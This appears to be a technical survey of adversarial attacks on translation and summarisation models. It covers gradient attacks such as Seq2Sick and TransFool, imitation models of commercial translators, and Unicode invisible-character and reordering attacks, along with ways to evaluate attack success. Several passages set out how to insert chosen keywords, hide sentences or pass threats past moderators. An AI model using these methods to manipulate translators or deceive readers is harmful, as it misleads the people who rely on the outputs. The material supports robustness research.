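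Suppose the threshold $\eta\lambda_1$ is 0.2. A change of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.3 and keeps its direction, while a change of length 0.15 becomes zero, so that word stays as it was. With the same weight, the more common penalty on squared length would divide every change by 1.4, leaving lengths of 0.36 and 0.11. Both words would still have moved slightly, and further gradient steps could turn both into new words. The group lasso tends to concentrate the edit in a few words where changing the vector reduces the loss most.

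The role of the third term in the objective is less clear. Every iteration starts from real words, where the distance to the nearest word is zero, so this penalty should have little effect unless the program takes several gradient steps between projections.

Frequent projection also has a drawback, because it can undo small gradient steps. If the vector must move 0.5 to get closer to a new word than to the old one, and each step moves it 0.1, then projecting after every step returns it to where it started. Seq2Sick as printed therefore needs steps large enough to reach another word in a single step.

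### How large the Seq2Sick edits were

The main results are now of historical interest because the attacked models were LSTMs, a recurrent design that transformers have since replaced. The paper describes an encoder that compresses the input into a single vector, but the models tested had attention in the decoder. Cheng and colleagues chose keywords at random from the output vocabulary, after removing words such as "a" and "the", and counted an attack as successful only if every keyword appeared in the output.

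| Task and average input | Keywords | Success | Words changed | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword summaries, 30.1 words | 1 | 99.8% | 2.04 | 7% |
| | 2 | 96.5% | 4.96 | 16% |
| | 3 | 43.0% | 8.86 | 29% |
| Translation, 11.5 words | 1 | 100% | 1.8 | 16% |
| | 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 | 35% |
| | 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 | 46% |

Only the one-keyword attack on summaries uses a small edit by a reasonable standard. Getting one keyword into a translation means changing about the same share of the input as getting two into a summary, and getting three into a translation means changing nearly half the sentence. The higher three-keyword success rate in translation, 69.6% against 43.0% in summarisation, therefore doesn't show that the translator was easier to steer with small edits. Success rates on two other summarisation datasets, DUC2003 and DUC2004, were close to those on Gigaword. They were 99.6%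 on both for one keyword, about 88% for two, and 38.3% and 37.4% respectively for three.

The non-overlap attack changed an average of 2.17 words per Gigaword sentence and succeeded on 86.0% of the sentences. In translation, it changed an average of 3.5 words and succeeded on 89.4%.

The number of changed words also doesn't measure how odd the replacements are. Seq2Sick got "police arrest" into a headline about Russian president Boris Yeltsin by changing two words in the source, from "nursing a respiratory infection" to "cops cops respiratory infection". The summary, "yeltsin stays home after police arrest", is fluent, false and damaging, but anyone who read the altered source would see that something was wrong with it. The attack also inserted the German for "dog sits" into a translation by changing "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes".

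Perplexity shows the same problem on a larger scale. On DUC2003 it rose from 102 for the original sentences to 160 with one keyword and 352 with two. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their examples keep the original syntactic structure, but this is hard to accept for the two-keyword attack.

Cheng and colleagues also tried the one-keyword attack on a transformer that reads word pieces, and report a success rate 17% lower. The original rates were almost 100%, so the transformer's rate was about 83% whether the drop is relative or in percentage points, which is still high. The edited inputs also resembled the originals less, with BLEU 0.13 lower. They take these results as evidence that transformers are more robust, but the change from whole words to word pieces may explain part of the difference.

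### Projecting through a language model

Seq2Sick uses the translator's embeddings to decide which word is nearest. The translator learns these embeddings for translation, so two words with nearby embeddings may not mean similar things to a reader. The targeted attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues instead measures distance in a language model's embedding space, on the theory that language models capture word meaning better.

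The two models have different embeddings, so the attack needs a way to convert one kind into the other. Sadrizadeh and colleagues trained a linear function for this, together with the language model GPT-2, on a collection of Wikipedia text. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. Find the output position where the keyword is closest to winning.
2. Move the translator's embeddings down the slope of a combined loss, made up of the keyword's cross-entropy at that position and $\alpha$ times the average distance between the original and edited words in the language model's space.
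3. Convert the moved vectors into the language model's space, and for each one find the token with the highest cosine similarity, meaning the one whose vector points in the most similar direction.
4. If this gives a sentence the search has not seen before, adopt it and check its translation for the keyword. Otherwise keep the unrounded vectors and take another gradient step.

The fourth step prevents projection from repeatedly undoing small updates. The vectors can accumulate changes over many iterations, and the search switches to real words only when this produces a new sentence. The attack starts with $\alpha = 10$, which keeps the edit close to the original. If that fails, it tries 4 and then 1.

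Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested the attack on Marian models from English to French and German, using 1,000 news sentences for each. One target was the word for "war"; the others were tokens from the model's own ranking. The table gives success rates, with the similarity between original and edited inputs in brackets:

| Target | French, new attack | French, Seq2Sick | German, new attack | German, Seq2Sick |
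|---|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 99.3% (0.83) | 86.7% (0.73) | 83.8% (0.77) | 27.4% (0.74) |
| 2nd most likely | 76.1% (0.91) | 69.3% (0.92) | 78.6% (0.90) | 68.7% (0.92) |
| 10th most likely | 80.8% (0.87) | 63.9% (0.88) | 75.3% (0.86) | 61.7% (0.86) |
| 100th most likely | 85.5% (0.84) | 61.9% (0.83) | 80.8% (0.83) | 62.6% (0.81) |

The new attack succeeded more often in every case, and it took 8.2 seconds to insert "guerre" (war) into a French translation, compared with 38.4 seconds for Seq2Sick. It scored higher on similarity only for the harder targets, and this comparison is rough because the averages include only successful attacks, and the two methods succeeded on different sentences.

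Surprisingly, "guerre" was easier to insert than the model's second choice, possibly because the search can put "war" or a related word into the English sentence, making "guerre" the correct translation. Seq2Sick did something like this when the target was "programme", changing "rescue package" to "rescue Programs". The paper prints the German target as "krieg", without the capital letter that German nouns require. If the attack used that spelling, the translator would have been less likely to produce it, which could explain the much lower German rates.

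The comparison with Seq2Sick doesn't isolate the language model's contribution, but the same group ran another test that isolates it better. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) describes an untargeted attack that uses nearly the same search to make translations worse. Its objective has three parts: the translator's average log-probability for the correct translation, which the attack lowers; the distance from the original words in the language model's embedding space; and the language model's own loss, which is lower for more fluent sentences. The attack stops when the translation's BLEU score falls to 40% of its original value or after 500 iterations.

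TransFool attacked a Marian English-to-French model using either the language model's embeddings or the translator's own, with settings adjusted to make the success rates about equal. With the language model's embeddings, 69.5% of attacks succeeded, and the edited inputs had a similarity of 0.85 to the originals and a perplexity of 177. With the translator's embeddings, the figures were 68.3%, 0.78 and 193. The language model's embeddings thus mainly make the edits less noticeable at a given success rate.

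TransFool at least halved the BLEU score for 69.4% of sentences on that Marian model and 60.7% on mBART50. It changed 13.9% and 10.6% of the tokens, or about four and three in an average 27-token sentence. Seq2Sick succeeded on only 27.0% and 25.5% of sentences, but Sadrizadeh and colleagues had to adapt it to a goal it was not designed for. kNN, a simpler method that swaps important tokens for their neighbours in the translator's embedding space, succeeded on 36.5% and 30.8%. It took 1.45 seconds per sentence on a data-centre GPU, compared with 26.45 for TransFool and 38.85 for Seq2Sick.

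BLEU can drop even when the translator hasn't made a mistake. In one example, TransFool changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in the input. The French translation correctly mentioned Quebec, which lowers the score against a reference that mentions Oregon. But it also left out "The most eager is" at the start of the sentence, which was an error.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues therefore translated the French back into English and compared the result with the input using BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity. The average score was 0.81 for original sentences and 0.73 for attacked ones. The drop indicates that the attack damaged the translations, though less than the main reported success rate suggests. The model that translated back into English may also handle unusual sentences badly, which would lower the score even if the victim model made no error.

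They calculated all their results after turning the edited tokens back into text and tokenising it again. Anyone who replaces word pieces should do the same, because two pieces that the search put side by side may merge or split differently when the real system tokenises the text. The press officer can publish only text, so an edit that works only as a list of token numbers is of no use to them.

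### Searching over a distribution of edits

Projection limits the search to one sentence at a time. An attack can instead learn a probability for every possible token at every position, then draw complete sentences from that distribution. Wu and colleagues do this in TWGA, which aims to remove the translation of a chosen source word. They adapted the approach from an attack on text classifiers.

TWGA starts with a table $P$ that has a row for each input token and a column for each token in the vocabulary. In each row, the entry for the original token is positive and the rest are zero. For a 36-token sentence and the English vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens, the table has about 1.7 million entries. The attack never changes the rows for the chosen word, so it cannot succeed by deleting that word from the source.

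To turn a row into a choice of token, TWGA adds random noise $g$ from a Gumbel distribution and applies a softmax with temperature $\tau$:

$$\Gamma_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((P_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/\tau\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((P_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/\tau\big)}$$

With this type of noise, each token has the highest total exactly as often as its probability under an ordinary softmax of the row. Suppose a row has only two plausible entries, 2 for "helps" and 0 for "aids". "Helps" will have the higher total in 88% of draws. If the noise in one draw is 0.3 for "helps" and 1.1 for "aids", the totals are 2.3 and 1.1, and a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.77 and 0.23. A temperature of 0.3 gives 0.98 and 0.02, which almost amounts to choosing "helps" alone.

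The weights in $\Gamma$ vary smoothly with $P$, and the victim can take a weighted average of token embeddings as input in place of a single token's embedding. The gradient of the loss can therefore pass back through the average to the table. TWGA then lowers its removal loss together with the losses of two language models, one left-to-right and one right-to-left, which penalize sentences that are not fluent.

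An average of "helps" and "aids" is not a real word, so the distribution could mislead the attacker just as freely moved embeddings could. TWGA guards against this by testing actual sentences. Up to 100 times, it draws fresh noise, takes the highest-weighted token at each position and checks the translation. A replacement must match the original in capitalisation and in whether it is a word fragment that continues into the next piece.

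On a transformer that translates English into Chinese, TWGA changed 12.2% of the input tokens, or four to five in a sentence of average length (36 tokens). Seq2Sick, adapted to the same goal, changed 14.6%. Targeted Flips, which chooses token replacements from a first-order estimate like HotFlip's, changed only 6.9%. TWGA succeeded more often than either and needed about 30 queries for each successful example, compared with 264 for Seq2Sick and 1,466 for Targeted Flips.

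In *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023) had already used a Gumbel-softmax search to make translations worse. Their similarity term compares contextual embeddings, in which a token's vector depends on the words around it, and gives rare tokens more weight. After 100 optimisation steps, they draw 100 sentences and keep the one with the worst translation. From English to French, the attack at least halved BLEU for 71.8% of sentences on Marian, with 12.2% of tokens changed, and for 65.2% on mBART50, with 8.9% changed.

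Those rates are slightly higher than TransFool's, although the test sentences were different. The search is also faster, taking 2.9 seconds for the optimisation and 4.8 for the sampling on the same type of GPU. Drawing 100 sentences gives the attacker more chances to succeed, so a fair comparison would allow every method the same number of attempts. A typical edit changed "working group" to "working Players". The German translation then left "Migration and Integration Working Players" in English, as if it were a name.

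### Gradient attacks since 2024

A later attack on Marian and mBART50 adds one word instead of replacing several. *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) puts the word between two sentences so that the translator leaves out the second. The loss is the cross-entropy between the translation of the whole text and the translation of the first sentence alone. Each gradient step moves the added word's vector, and the search then takes the 20 nearest tokens and picks the one that GPT-2 scores as most fluent in context. In one example, adding "Although" made the French translation of a news item omit the next sentence, which gave away a password.

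Across five hidden sentences, the attack succeeded on an average of 76% of inputs for Marian from English to French, 50% for Marian from English to German and 71% for mBART50 from English to French. An older attack without the fluency requirement did about as well (75%, 52% and 71%), but its texts had nearly twice the perplexity. Longer sentences were usually harder to hide. On the French Marian model, "I planted the bomb" disappeared in 94% of cases and a sentence with a password in 58%. On the German model, the password sentence disappeared in only 14%.

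The test for success is rather loose. A translation passes if it is within five tokens of the translation of the first sentence. The French for "it's all fake" may be five tokens or fewer, so an output that translated the hidden sentence in full could count as a success. This probably didn't happen often, because the average BLEU between the two translations was 0.96, and four extra tokens after a 27-token translation would lower the score to about 0.86. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also don't report how often the translators drop the second sentence without any added word. Some translators may do this anyway if their training data consisted mostly of single sentences, so it is uncertain how much the attack itself contributes.

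Researchers have also used gradient search to build harder translation tests. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) presents ATO, a method that combines HotFlip's first-order estimate with a beam search over whole texts. At each step, ATO computes gradients for 50 versions of the text, samples 64 promising replacements for each, and runs its scoring models on the roughly 3,200 resulting candidates. It keeps the best ones, along with a few random ones so that the search does not settle too early on one kind of edit.

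ATO uses gradients from Sentinel, a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, and from a grammar classifier. It doesn't use the translator's gradients, so its edits don't target the weaknesses of any particular translator. The same search would become a white-box attack if a differentiable translator and quality measure replaced Sentinel.

Kalikman and colleagues tested ATO on 200 texts, three translators and five target languages. The stronger version of ATO lowered the average XCOMET score, which ranges from 0 to 1, from 0.93 to 0.82. The score fell by 0.13 for NLLB-200 (an encoder-decoder with 3.3 billion parameters), 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma. The latter two, newer translators built on language models, were only slightly less affected than the older NLLB-200. NLLB-200 sometimes skipped a word that did not fit its context, and in one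 case it dropped an entire sentence that it had translated correctly before the edit.

These edits are large, however. The stronger version first lets the text turn into nonsense, then repairs its fluency without having to keep the meaning. For example, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

The milder version, which replaces one to three whole words, lowered XCOMET to 0.86. Kalikman and colleagues got the same score by asking the language model Qwen to replace two words. Human readers rated the milder version's texts 2.9 out of 5 for grammar and Qwen's 3.8. They also rated translations of the milder version's texts slightly lower, at 3.5 compared with 3.9 for Qwen's, but the confidence intervals overlap. Gradients thus had no clear advantage over a simple prompt for small edits meant only to make a text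 harder to translate.

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) pursues the same aim with reinforcement learning, in which a text generator learns from a score for each finished sentence. One of its two ways of estimating difficulty is to translate the sentence and rate the translation with a quality model called CometKiwi. This method needs only the translator's output, so an attacker without access to the weights could also use it.

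## Finding the edit when only the outputs can be seen

Someone testing Google Translate from outside can't compute gradients, because Google keeps the weights private. The service also returns only finished text, so the tester can't see the logits needed to compute a keyword loss. The tester can still query the service repeatedly and compare the outputs, train a local copy and attack that, or exploit the difference between how text looks on a screen and how a computer stores it.

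### Scoring edits by the output they produce

The most direct method is to try an edit and score the output. Roth and colleagues note that this measures an edit's effect exactly but is slow. Testers therefore usually start by finding which words matter most. Suppose a sentence has 30 words. Deleting each word in turn takes 30 queries, and trying 20 synonyms for each of the five most influential words takes another 100. The sentiment attack by Raina and Gales works this way, so it needs no access to the translator's weights.

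A tester who sees only the outputs has to score each edit from the generated text. This is easier when the goal is to change sentiment, because a classifier can give each translation a score that rises gradually, than when the goal is to make a keyword appear, because the keyword is either present or absent. Suppose a model writes the headline "Policeman helps protesters", and the logit for "arrests" is 5.0 below the logit for "helps". An edit that reduces the gap to 0.8 leaves the headline unchanged, so it looks useless to a tester who can't see the logits.

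Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023), in *Translate your gibberish*, tested what a search could find in DeepL, Google and Yandex with 1,000 queries to each. They were not making small edits to real sentences. They looked for seven-letter Russian strings that are not words but that the translator nevertheless turns into English. There are about 43 billion such strings, and the search minimises

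$$P(w) = s(T[w]) - s(w) + \text{penalty}$$

where $w$ is the string, $T[w]$ its translation and $s$ the perplexity under GPT-2. The penalty rules out translations that are very short or contain symbols. A low value therefore means fluent output from a senseless input. The optimiser, PROTES, keeps a probability distribution over all the strings, draws 50 at a time and shifts the distribution towards the best five.

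DeepL turned 13 of its 33 best strings into English words or phrases such as "Synopsis:" and "READ MORE". It spelled out most of the others in Latin letters, which is a sensible way to handle a non-word. Google turned 11 of its 33 into "Kommersant", the name of a Russian newspaper. Combinations of strings could produce whole sentences, including "Greetings from the Greetings Department of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs" from DeepL, though Chertkov and colleagues picked the published examples by hand.

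They also found that DeepL can fail on readable input. When they gave it some of its own long English outputs to translate back into Russian, it returned unrelated phrases and, in one case, nothing. They give no failure rate and found this only in DeepL. Their main Google results came from an older version of the translator, loaded in an old browser, and newer browsers do not fully reproduce them. The study shows that 1,000 queries can uncover strange behaviour somewhere in a huge space of inputs. They did not attempt the harder task of steering the translation of one particular sentence.

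### Training a copy of a commercial translator

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, queried the victim model to build a copy of it, which they could then attack with gradients. The example of Google's translator turning 102°F into 22°C comes from this work.

They sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public training set to Google, Bing and Systran and collected the German translations. For each service, they trained a large transformer on the resulting sentence pairs. This imitation model learns to reproduce the service's output, including its errors.

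The researchers first tested the method on their own translation models. A victim trained to translate TED talks from German scored 34.6 BLEU, and an imitation with the same design and source sentences scored 34.4. An imitation with a different design, trained on parliamentary debates, still reached 33.8, although it needed three times as much data. An attacker therefore doesn't have to know the victim's design or training data.

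The copies of the commercial services were also close:

| Service | BLEU on news, service | BLEU on news, copy | BLEU between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 |

The last column matters most for an attacker, because two equally good translators can make different mistakes. For comparison, two transformers that Wallace and colleagues trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other. That figure comes from the German talks, so it is only a rough baseline, but it suggests that the copies had learned more than general translation skill. The method also worked for Nepali to English, where the copy of Google's system scored 22.0, Google's own scored 22.1, and the best public system scored 15.1.

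Wallace and colleagues estimated that the English-to-German data would cost $12,803 through Google's paid interface and $6,000 through Bing's. Scraping a free web demo would cost about $10 in rented computing. At five seconds a sentence, one machine would take over eight months to do this, but an attacker could divide the work among many machines. They found that many public demos did not limit queries. None of these figures includes the cost of training the copy.

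### What the attacks asked for and how often they transferred

Wallace and colleagues designed four attacks. For each, they used the copy's gradients to shortlist 50 replacements at each input position, then ran the copy on those candidates to find the best one.

A targeted flip replaces one word of the translation with its opposite. The attack picked a random output word that had an antonym in a German dictionary database and minimised the antonym's cross-entropy at that position. The search was not allowed to put English words for the antonym or its synonyms into the input, because the changed translation would then have been correct.

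"Malicious nonsense" works in the other direction. It starts with a threatening sentence and replaces the words one by one, keeping the translation the same, until the input looks like gibberish. Google, for instance, translated one such input as the German for "I will bomb the country". Someone could use this to get a threat past moderators who read only the source language.

Wallace and colleagues tested both attacks on 200 news sentences. The transfer rate in the table is the share of successful attacks on the copy that also worked on the real service. Multiplying it by the success rate on the copy gives the attack's success rate against the service across all sentences.

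| Attack and service | Success on the copy | Tokens changed | Transfer rate | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip, Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Flip, Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Flip, Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Nonsense, Google | 88.0% | 34.3% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Nonsense, Bing | 90.5% | 29.2% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Nonsense, Systran | 91.0% | 37.4% | 11.0% | 10% |

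So a flip that works on the copy usually fails on the service. This is a serious problem for an attacker who has to get a particular sentence mistranslated at the first attempt, but less so for one who can check each edit against the live service and discard the failures.

The other two attacks are universal, meaning that one phrase should work on any input. Wallace and colleagues found these phrases by averaging the gradient over a batch of sentences. The first phrase is meant to ruin the translation. When they added it to inputs for Systran, the new translations scored only 5.46 BLEU against the original translations. Two random phrases of the same length gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so the extra words alone don't explain the damage.

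The second phrase makes the translator leave out both the phrase and whatever follows it. The one-word attack that Sadrizadeh and colleagues published in 2024 has the same aim. Wallace and colleagues tested their phrase by combining ten harmless openings with ten endings that resembled secret messages, and Bing dropped the ending in 76 of the 100 cases. They don't report how often Bing would have dropped the ending after a random phrase, although they ran that control for the first universal attack.

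### Whether the copy is worth its cost

Wallace and colleagues also attacked a transformer they had trained without querying Google, using the human translations in the public data. Those attacks transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which they describe as about half the rate for the imitation model. They probably mean the 17.5% rate for malicious nonsense, since half of the 22.0% rate for flips would be 11%.

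An attacker who doesn't mind which sentence goes wrong would need about 11 attempts per success at a success rate of 8.8%, and about six at 17.5%. Saving five or six attempts per success does not justify 4.5 million queries unless the attacker wants hundreds of thousands of successes. The copy makes more sense for someone who has few chances to test an edit or who wants a free translator anyway.

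Wallace and colleagues saw a larger difference when they attacked their own models. Malicious nonsense transferred from a copy to its victim 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two transformers trained on separate halves of the same data. Commercial services may be harder targets because they process text before and after translation in ways the copy cannot fully learn.

All the attacks on the commercial services date from April 2020. Wallace and colleagues reported them to the three companies, and the services have probably changed a lot since then, so the transfer rates may no longer hold. Later tests of Google Translate used other attacks, so they do not show whether the 2020 attacks would still work.

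### A smaller stand-in, tested in 2025

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, tried a substitute for the victim that needs far fewer resources. They designed their attack, TDOA, mainly for classifiers, including language models such as GPT-4.1 prompted to label texts. They extended it to translation by treating each possible translation as a label.

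TDOA sends only 50 texts to the victim model. It turns each text and its output into vectors, sorts them into three clusters, and trains a small local classifier to predict the cluster, not the translation, from the text. To attack a sentence, it finds the cluster furthest in meaning from that sentence, deletes each word in turn to see which deletions move the classifier's prediction towards that cluster, and replaces those words with synonyms.

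The table below shows the results for Google Translate from English to French. The BLEU column gives the drop in BLEU as a share of the original score.

| Method | Fall in BLEU | Similarity of edited input | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTES | 20% | 0.69 | 45.7 |
| TransFool | 21% | 0.83 | 18.2 |
| Morpheus | 15% | 0.89 | 5.6 |
| TDOA, one attempt | 23% | 0.88 | 1 |
| TDOA, best of five | 27% | 0.87 | 5 |

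Morpheus changes only the grammatical forms of words, such as tense and number, so its edited inputs stay closest to the originals. The query counts for TDOA leave out the 50 queries used to train the classifier. Those 50 add little if the attacker has hundreds of sentences to edit, but they are nearly all the queries needed to attack a single sentence.

Translation into Chinese degraded more, by 41% on Google after one attempt and by 57% on both Alibaba's and Baidu's translators. Wang and colleagues beat the best older method by at most 0.11. They write that they surpass earlier results by up to 0.64, but that is the largest fall in BLEU itself, on Alibaba's translator into Chinese. PROTES degraded Baidu's translations into Chinese more than TDOA did, by 68% against 60%, although its inputs were much less like the originals.

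These numbers show that commercial translators were still sensitive to small changes of wording in 2025. They are weak evidence of an adversarial flaw, however, because the comparison has no baseline of random synonym substitutions, which would probably lower BLEU too. TDOA also doesn't let the attacker choose what the translation becomes, because a classifier with three categories contains no information about which edit would turn "helps" into "arrests".

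### Characters that a reader does not see

Every edit so far changes something that a careful reader could notice. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, changed only the way the computer stores the text. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, makes this possible in several ways, and they tested four:

- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen. Inside a word, they can make the tokeniser split it into pieces.
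- Homoglyphs are different characters that look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic forms of "a". A word with a foreign letter in it may be missing from the model's vocabulary.
- Reorderings use control characters intended for mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English. The screen shows the letters in one order, while the model receives them in another.
- Deletions add a character followed by a backspace. The screen shows neither, but the model receives both. These are harder to use in practice because copying and pasting usually removes them.

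*Fall of Giants* (2021), published two months earlier, had already identified 24 zero-width characters that could disrupt commercial text services. By 2018, spammers were using zero-width characters in phishing emails to get past Microsoft's filters.

Boucher and colleagues chose the characters and their positions with differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. It starts with 32 random sets of changes, each written as a list of numbers. To improve a set, it takes another set, adds a multiple of the difference between two more, and mixes the result with the original. The new set replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. They ran the search for up to ten rounds, which takes roughly 350 translations per sentence if the program translates each candidate once.

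For untargeted attacks, the score is the Levenshtein distance between the new and original translations, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. For targeted attacks, the search should minimise the distance to the attacker's chosen text. The published listing maximises the score in both cases, so implementations need to reverse its sign for targeted attacks. Levenshtein distance is also a crude measure of closeness to the target text, because a translation can have a similar meaning but share few letters with the target.

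The main translation test used 500 sentences and an English-to-French transformer from Facebook. Translation quality fell as the number of changes rose from zero to five, and across all the kinds of model tested, three changes were enough to break most of them. For example, the model translated the unedited sentence "And I think about my father" perfectly, with a BLEU score of 100. When two invisible characters were added, one of them splitting "father" after "fat", the French sentence was about worrying over body fat and scored 12.4. With five, the model wrote "Et" ("and") dozens of times in a row, and the score fell to 0.9.

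Boucher and colleagues also attacked Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure translator, but the cost limited them to 20 sentences and at most three rounds of search. Edits found on one service also damaged translations on the other. This is less surprising than the transfer of word-level attacks, since a split word or unknown character is likely to cause trouble in any system that passes it to the model.

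Control over the output is much weaker. Boucher and colleagues report targeted success rates only for classifiers. Against a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, five changes produced the chosen label in up to 80% of cases. About 33% of attempts would have succeeded with no changes, because one of the three target labels was always the correct one.

They give only one targeted example for translation. On screen, a sentence asks the reader to send money to account 1234, but the computer stores the digits in reverse, so the French translation names account 4321. Because the translator correctly translates the text it receives, the attack needs no search or queries, but it can only rearrange characters that are already on the screen.

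Cleaning the input removes most of these effects. Boucher and colleagues converted each attacked sentence to an image and used optical character recognition (OCR) to turn it back into text. This stopped all the attacks based on invisible characters, reorderings and deletions, and most of those based on homoglyphs. It also lowered BLEU on ordinary text by 6.2%, because OCR makes mistakes. Deleting invisible characters takes less computation, and some systems seem to do it already. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the classifiers in the study, probably because their tokenisers ignored them.

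Models that read text as images, such as OCR systems, can also be attacked. *When Vision Fails* (2023) describes a gradient-free search that adds combining diacritical marks, the small accents that Unicode can attach to any letter, to mislead these models. The paper recommends removing the marks before the model runs, but some languages, such as Yoruba, need them.

Testers can use existing implementations of these attacks. TextAttack includes the method from *Bad Characters*, with goals for lowering BLEU and for producing a chosen output. The language model testing tool garak has a version that tries all four kinds of change.

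### Comparing the levels of access

The table lists these methods alongside a white-box attack. The figures come from different victim models, attack goals and years, so they allow only rough comparisons of scale.

| Method | Queries to the victim | Control over the output | What a reader of the input sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients on the victim itself | None to a live service | High: one keyword in up to 99% of translations | A few odd words |
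| Repeated queries | Tens to thousands per search | Limited to what the output text can score | Synonyms, misspellings or gibberish |
| Imitation model | 4.5 million once, then one per check | Moderate: a chosen word flips in 10–19% of sentences | About a tenth of the tokens changed |
| TDOA's small classifier | 50 once, then one to five per text | None beyond lower quality | Synonyms |
| Hidden characters | About 350 per sentence, or none for a reordering | Low, apart from reordered text | Nothing, or almost nothing |

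Besides the number of queries, an attacker has to consider how suspicious they look. A thousand variations on one sentence would stand out in a service's logs. The sentences used to train an imitation model are less conspicuous because they are ordinary news and web text, though their volume could still attract attention if the service limits or monitors use.

Black-box attacks also require the attacker to see the victim's outputs. The analyst's service is private, so the press officer cannot see its outputs, query it or imitate it. If the service runs an unmodified public model with the decoding settings the press officer guessed, an edit found on a downloaded copy should work every time. If the guess is wrong, the closest available figure is the 8.8% transfer from an ordinary transformer to Google in 2020, which was for a different task.

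Hidden characters would let the press officer publish a statement that looks normal. But they would probably garble the summary, which would give the analyst a reason to open the original.

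## Deciding whether an attack has really succeeded

Seq2Sick got "police arrest" into a summary about hunger in North Korea by changing two words of the source. "North korea is entering its fourth winter" became "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the model wrote "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". Cheng and colleagues count this as a success because both keywords appear. But "detectives" and "apprehended" are close in meaning to "police" and "arrest", so the model produced a fair headline for the garbled input.

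Their other two examples with these keywords are harder to judge. In one, the edit turned Congolese rebels into "nordic detectives", and the summary described Nordic police arresting people in Congo. The edited source mentions police but no arrest, so the model made up half of the attacker's message. The same is true of the Yeltsin headline, where "cops cops" accounts for "police" but not for "arrest".

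Cheng and colleagues noticed that the words Seq2Sick inserts tend to occur alongside the keywords in the training data. They concluded that the model had learned the association but could not determine where to focus. However, a summariser that outputs "police" when its input contains "detectives" is using such an association correctly.

An attack is valid only if the edited input does not itself justify the changed output. The most direct check is to have someone write a correct output for the edited input and compare the model's output with it. This requires a new reference for every edit, so researchers usually look for a check that takes less work.

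### Comparing the damage on both sides

In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed that an attack should keep the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. They pointed out that otherwise, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would count as an attack on a translation model even if it translated both sentences correctly.

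They measure the two sides separately. Source similarity, $s_{src}(x, \hat{x})$, compares the original input $x$ with the edited input $\hat{x}$ on a scale from 0 to 1. For the output, they score the translation against a human reference before and after the edit and take the relative fall:

$$d_{tgt} = \max\Big\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\hat{q}}{q}\Big\}$$

Here $q$ is the score of the model's translation of the original input and $\hat{q}$ the score of its translation of the edited input. The attack succeeds if

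$$S = s_{src} + d_{tgt} > 1$$

which is the same as $d_{tgt} > 1 - s_{src}$. In other words, the output has to lose a larger share of its meaning than the input did.

Suppose an edited source has a similarity of 0.85 to the original, and the quality of the translation falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The relative fall is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, so $S$ is 1.10 and the attack succeeds. If the same fall came from an edit with a similarity of 0.70, $S$ would be 0.95 and the attack would fail, because the source would have lost 30% in similarity and the translation only 25% in quality.

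An attack can count as successful under the sum even when its edit changes the input a lot. For example, an edit with a source similarity of 0.30 passes if the output's score falls by 75%. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only when a single figure is necessary.

An attack can also be valid even if its edit changes the source's meaning. When an attacker changes 100°F to 102°F and the German translation gives 22°C, the edit has slightly changed the source's meaning, but 22°C is still a wrong translation of 102°F. Requiring edits to preserve meaning works best for attacks that try to make the whole translation worse.

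For keyword attacks, Michel and colleagues suggest adapting the output score to reflect whether the keyword appears, and the source score to reflect whether its equivalent is absent from the input, but they don't give a formula. In the simplest version, $d_{tgt}$ is 1 when the keyword appears, and $s_{src}$ drops to 0 when the edit has put the keyword or an equivalent into the source. The North Korean headline then scores exactly 1 and correctly fails. But any other edit that produces the keyword would pass with a similarity just above 0, so a tester would also have to set a minimum similarity.

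### Choosing a score that agrees with readers

The criterion depends on a score for similarity of meaning. Michel and colleagues compared three such scores with human judgment: BLEU, the character-based chrF, and METEOR, which matches single words but also accepts stems, synonyms and paraphrases.

They attacked a recurrent French-to-English translator, changing one, two or three words per sentence. Annotators then rated 900 pairs of original and edited French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of reference and machine translations in English. The scale ran from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning, both well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. The table gives the correlation between each score and the ratings:

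| Language | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French source | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English output | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

ChrF correlated best with the ratings, although its lead over METEOR in English was not significant. But its correlation of 0.586 with the French ratings means that it accounts for only about a third of their variation.

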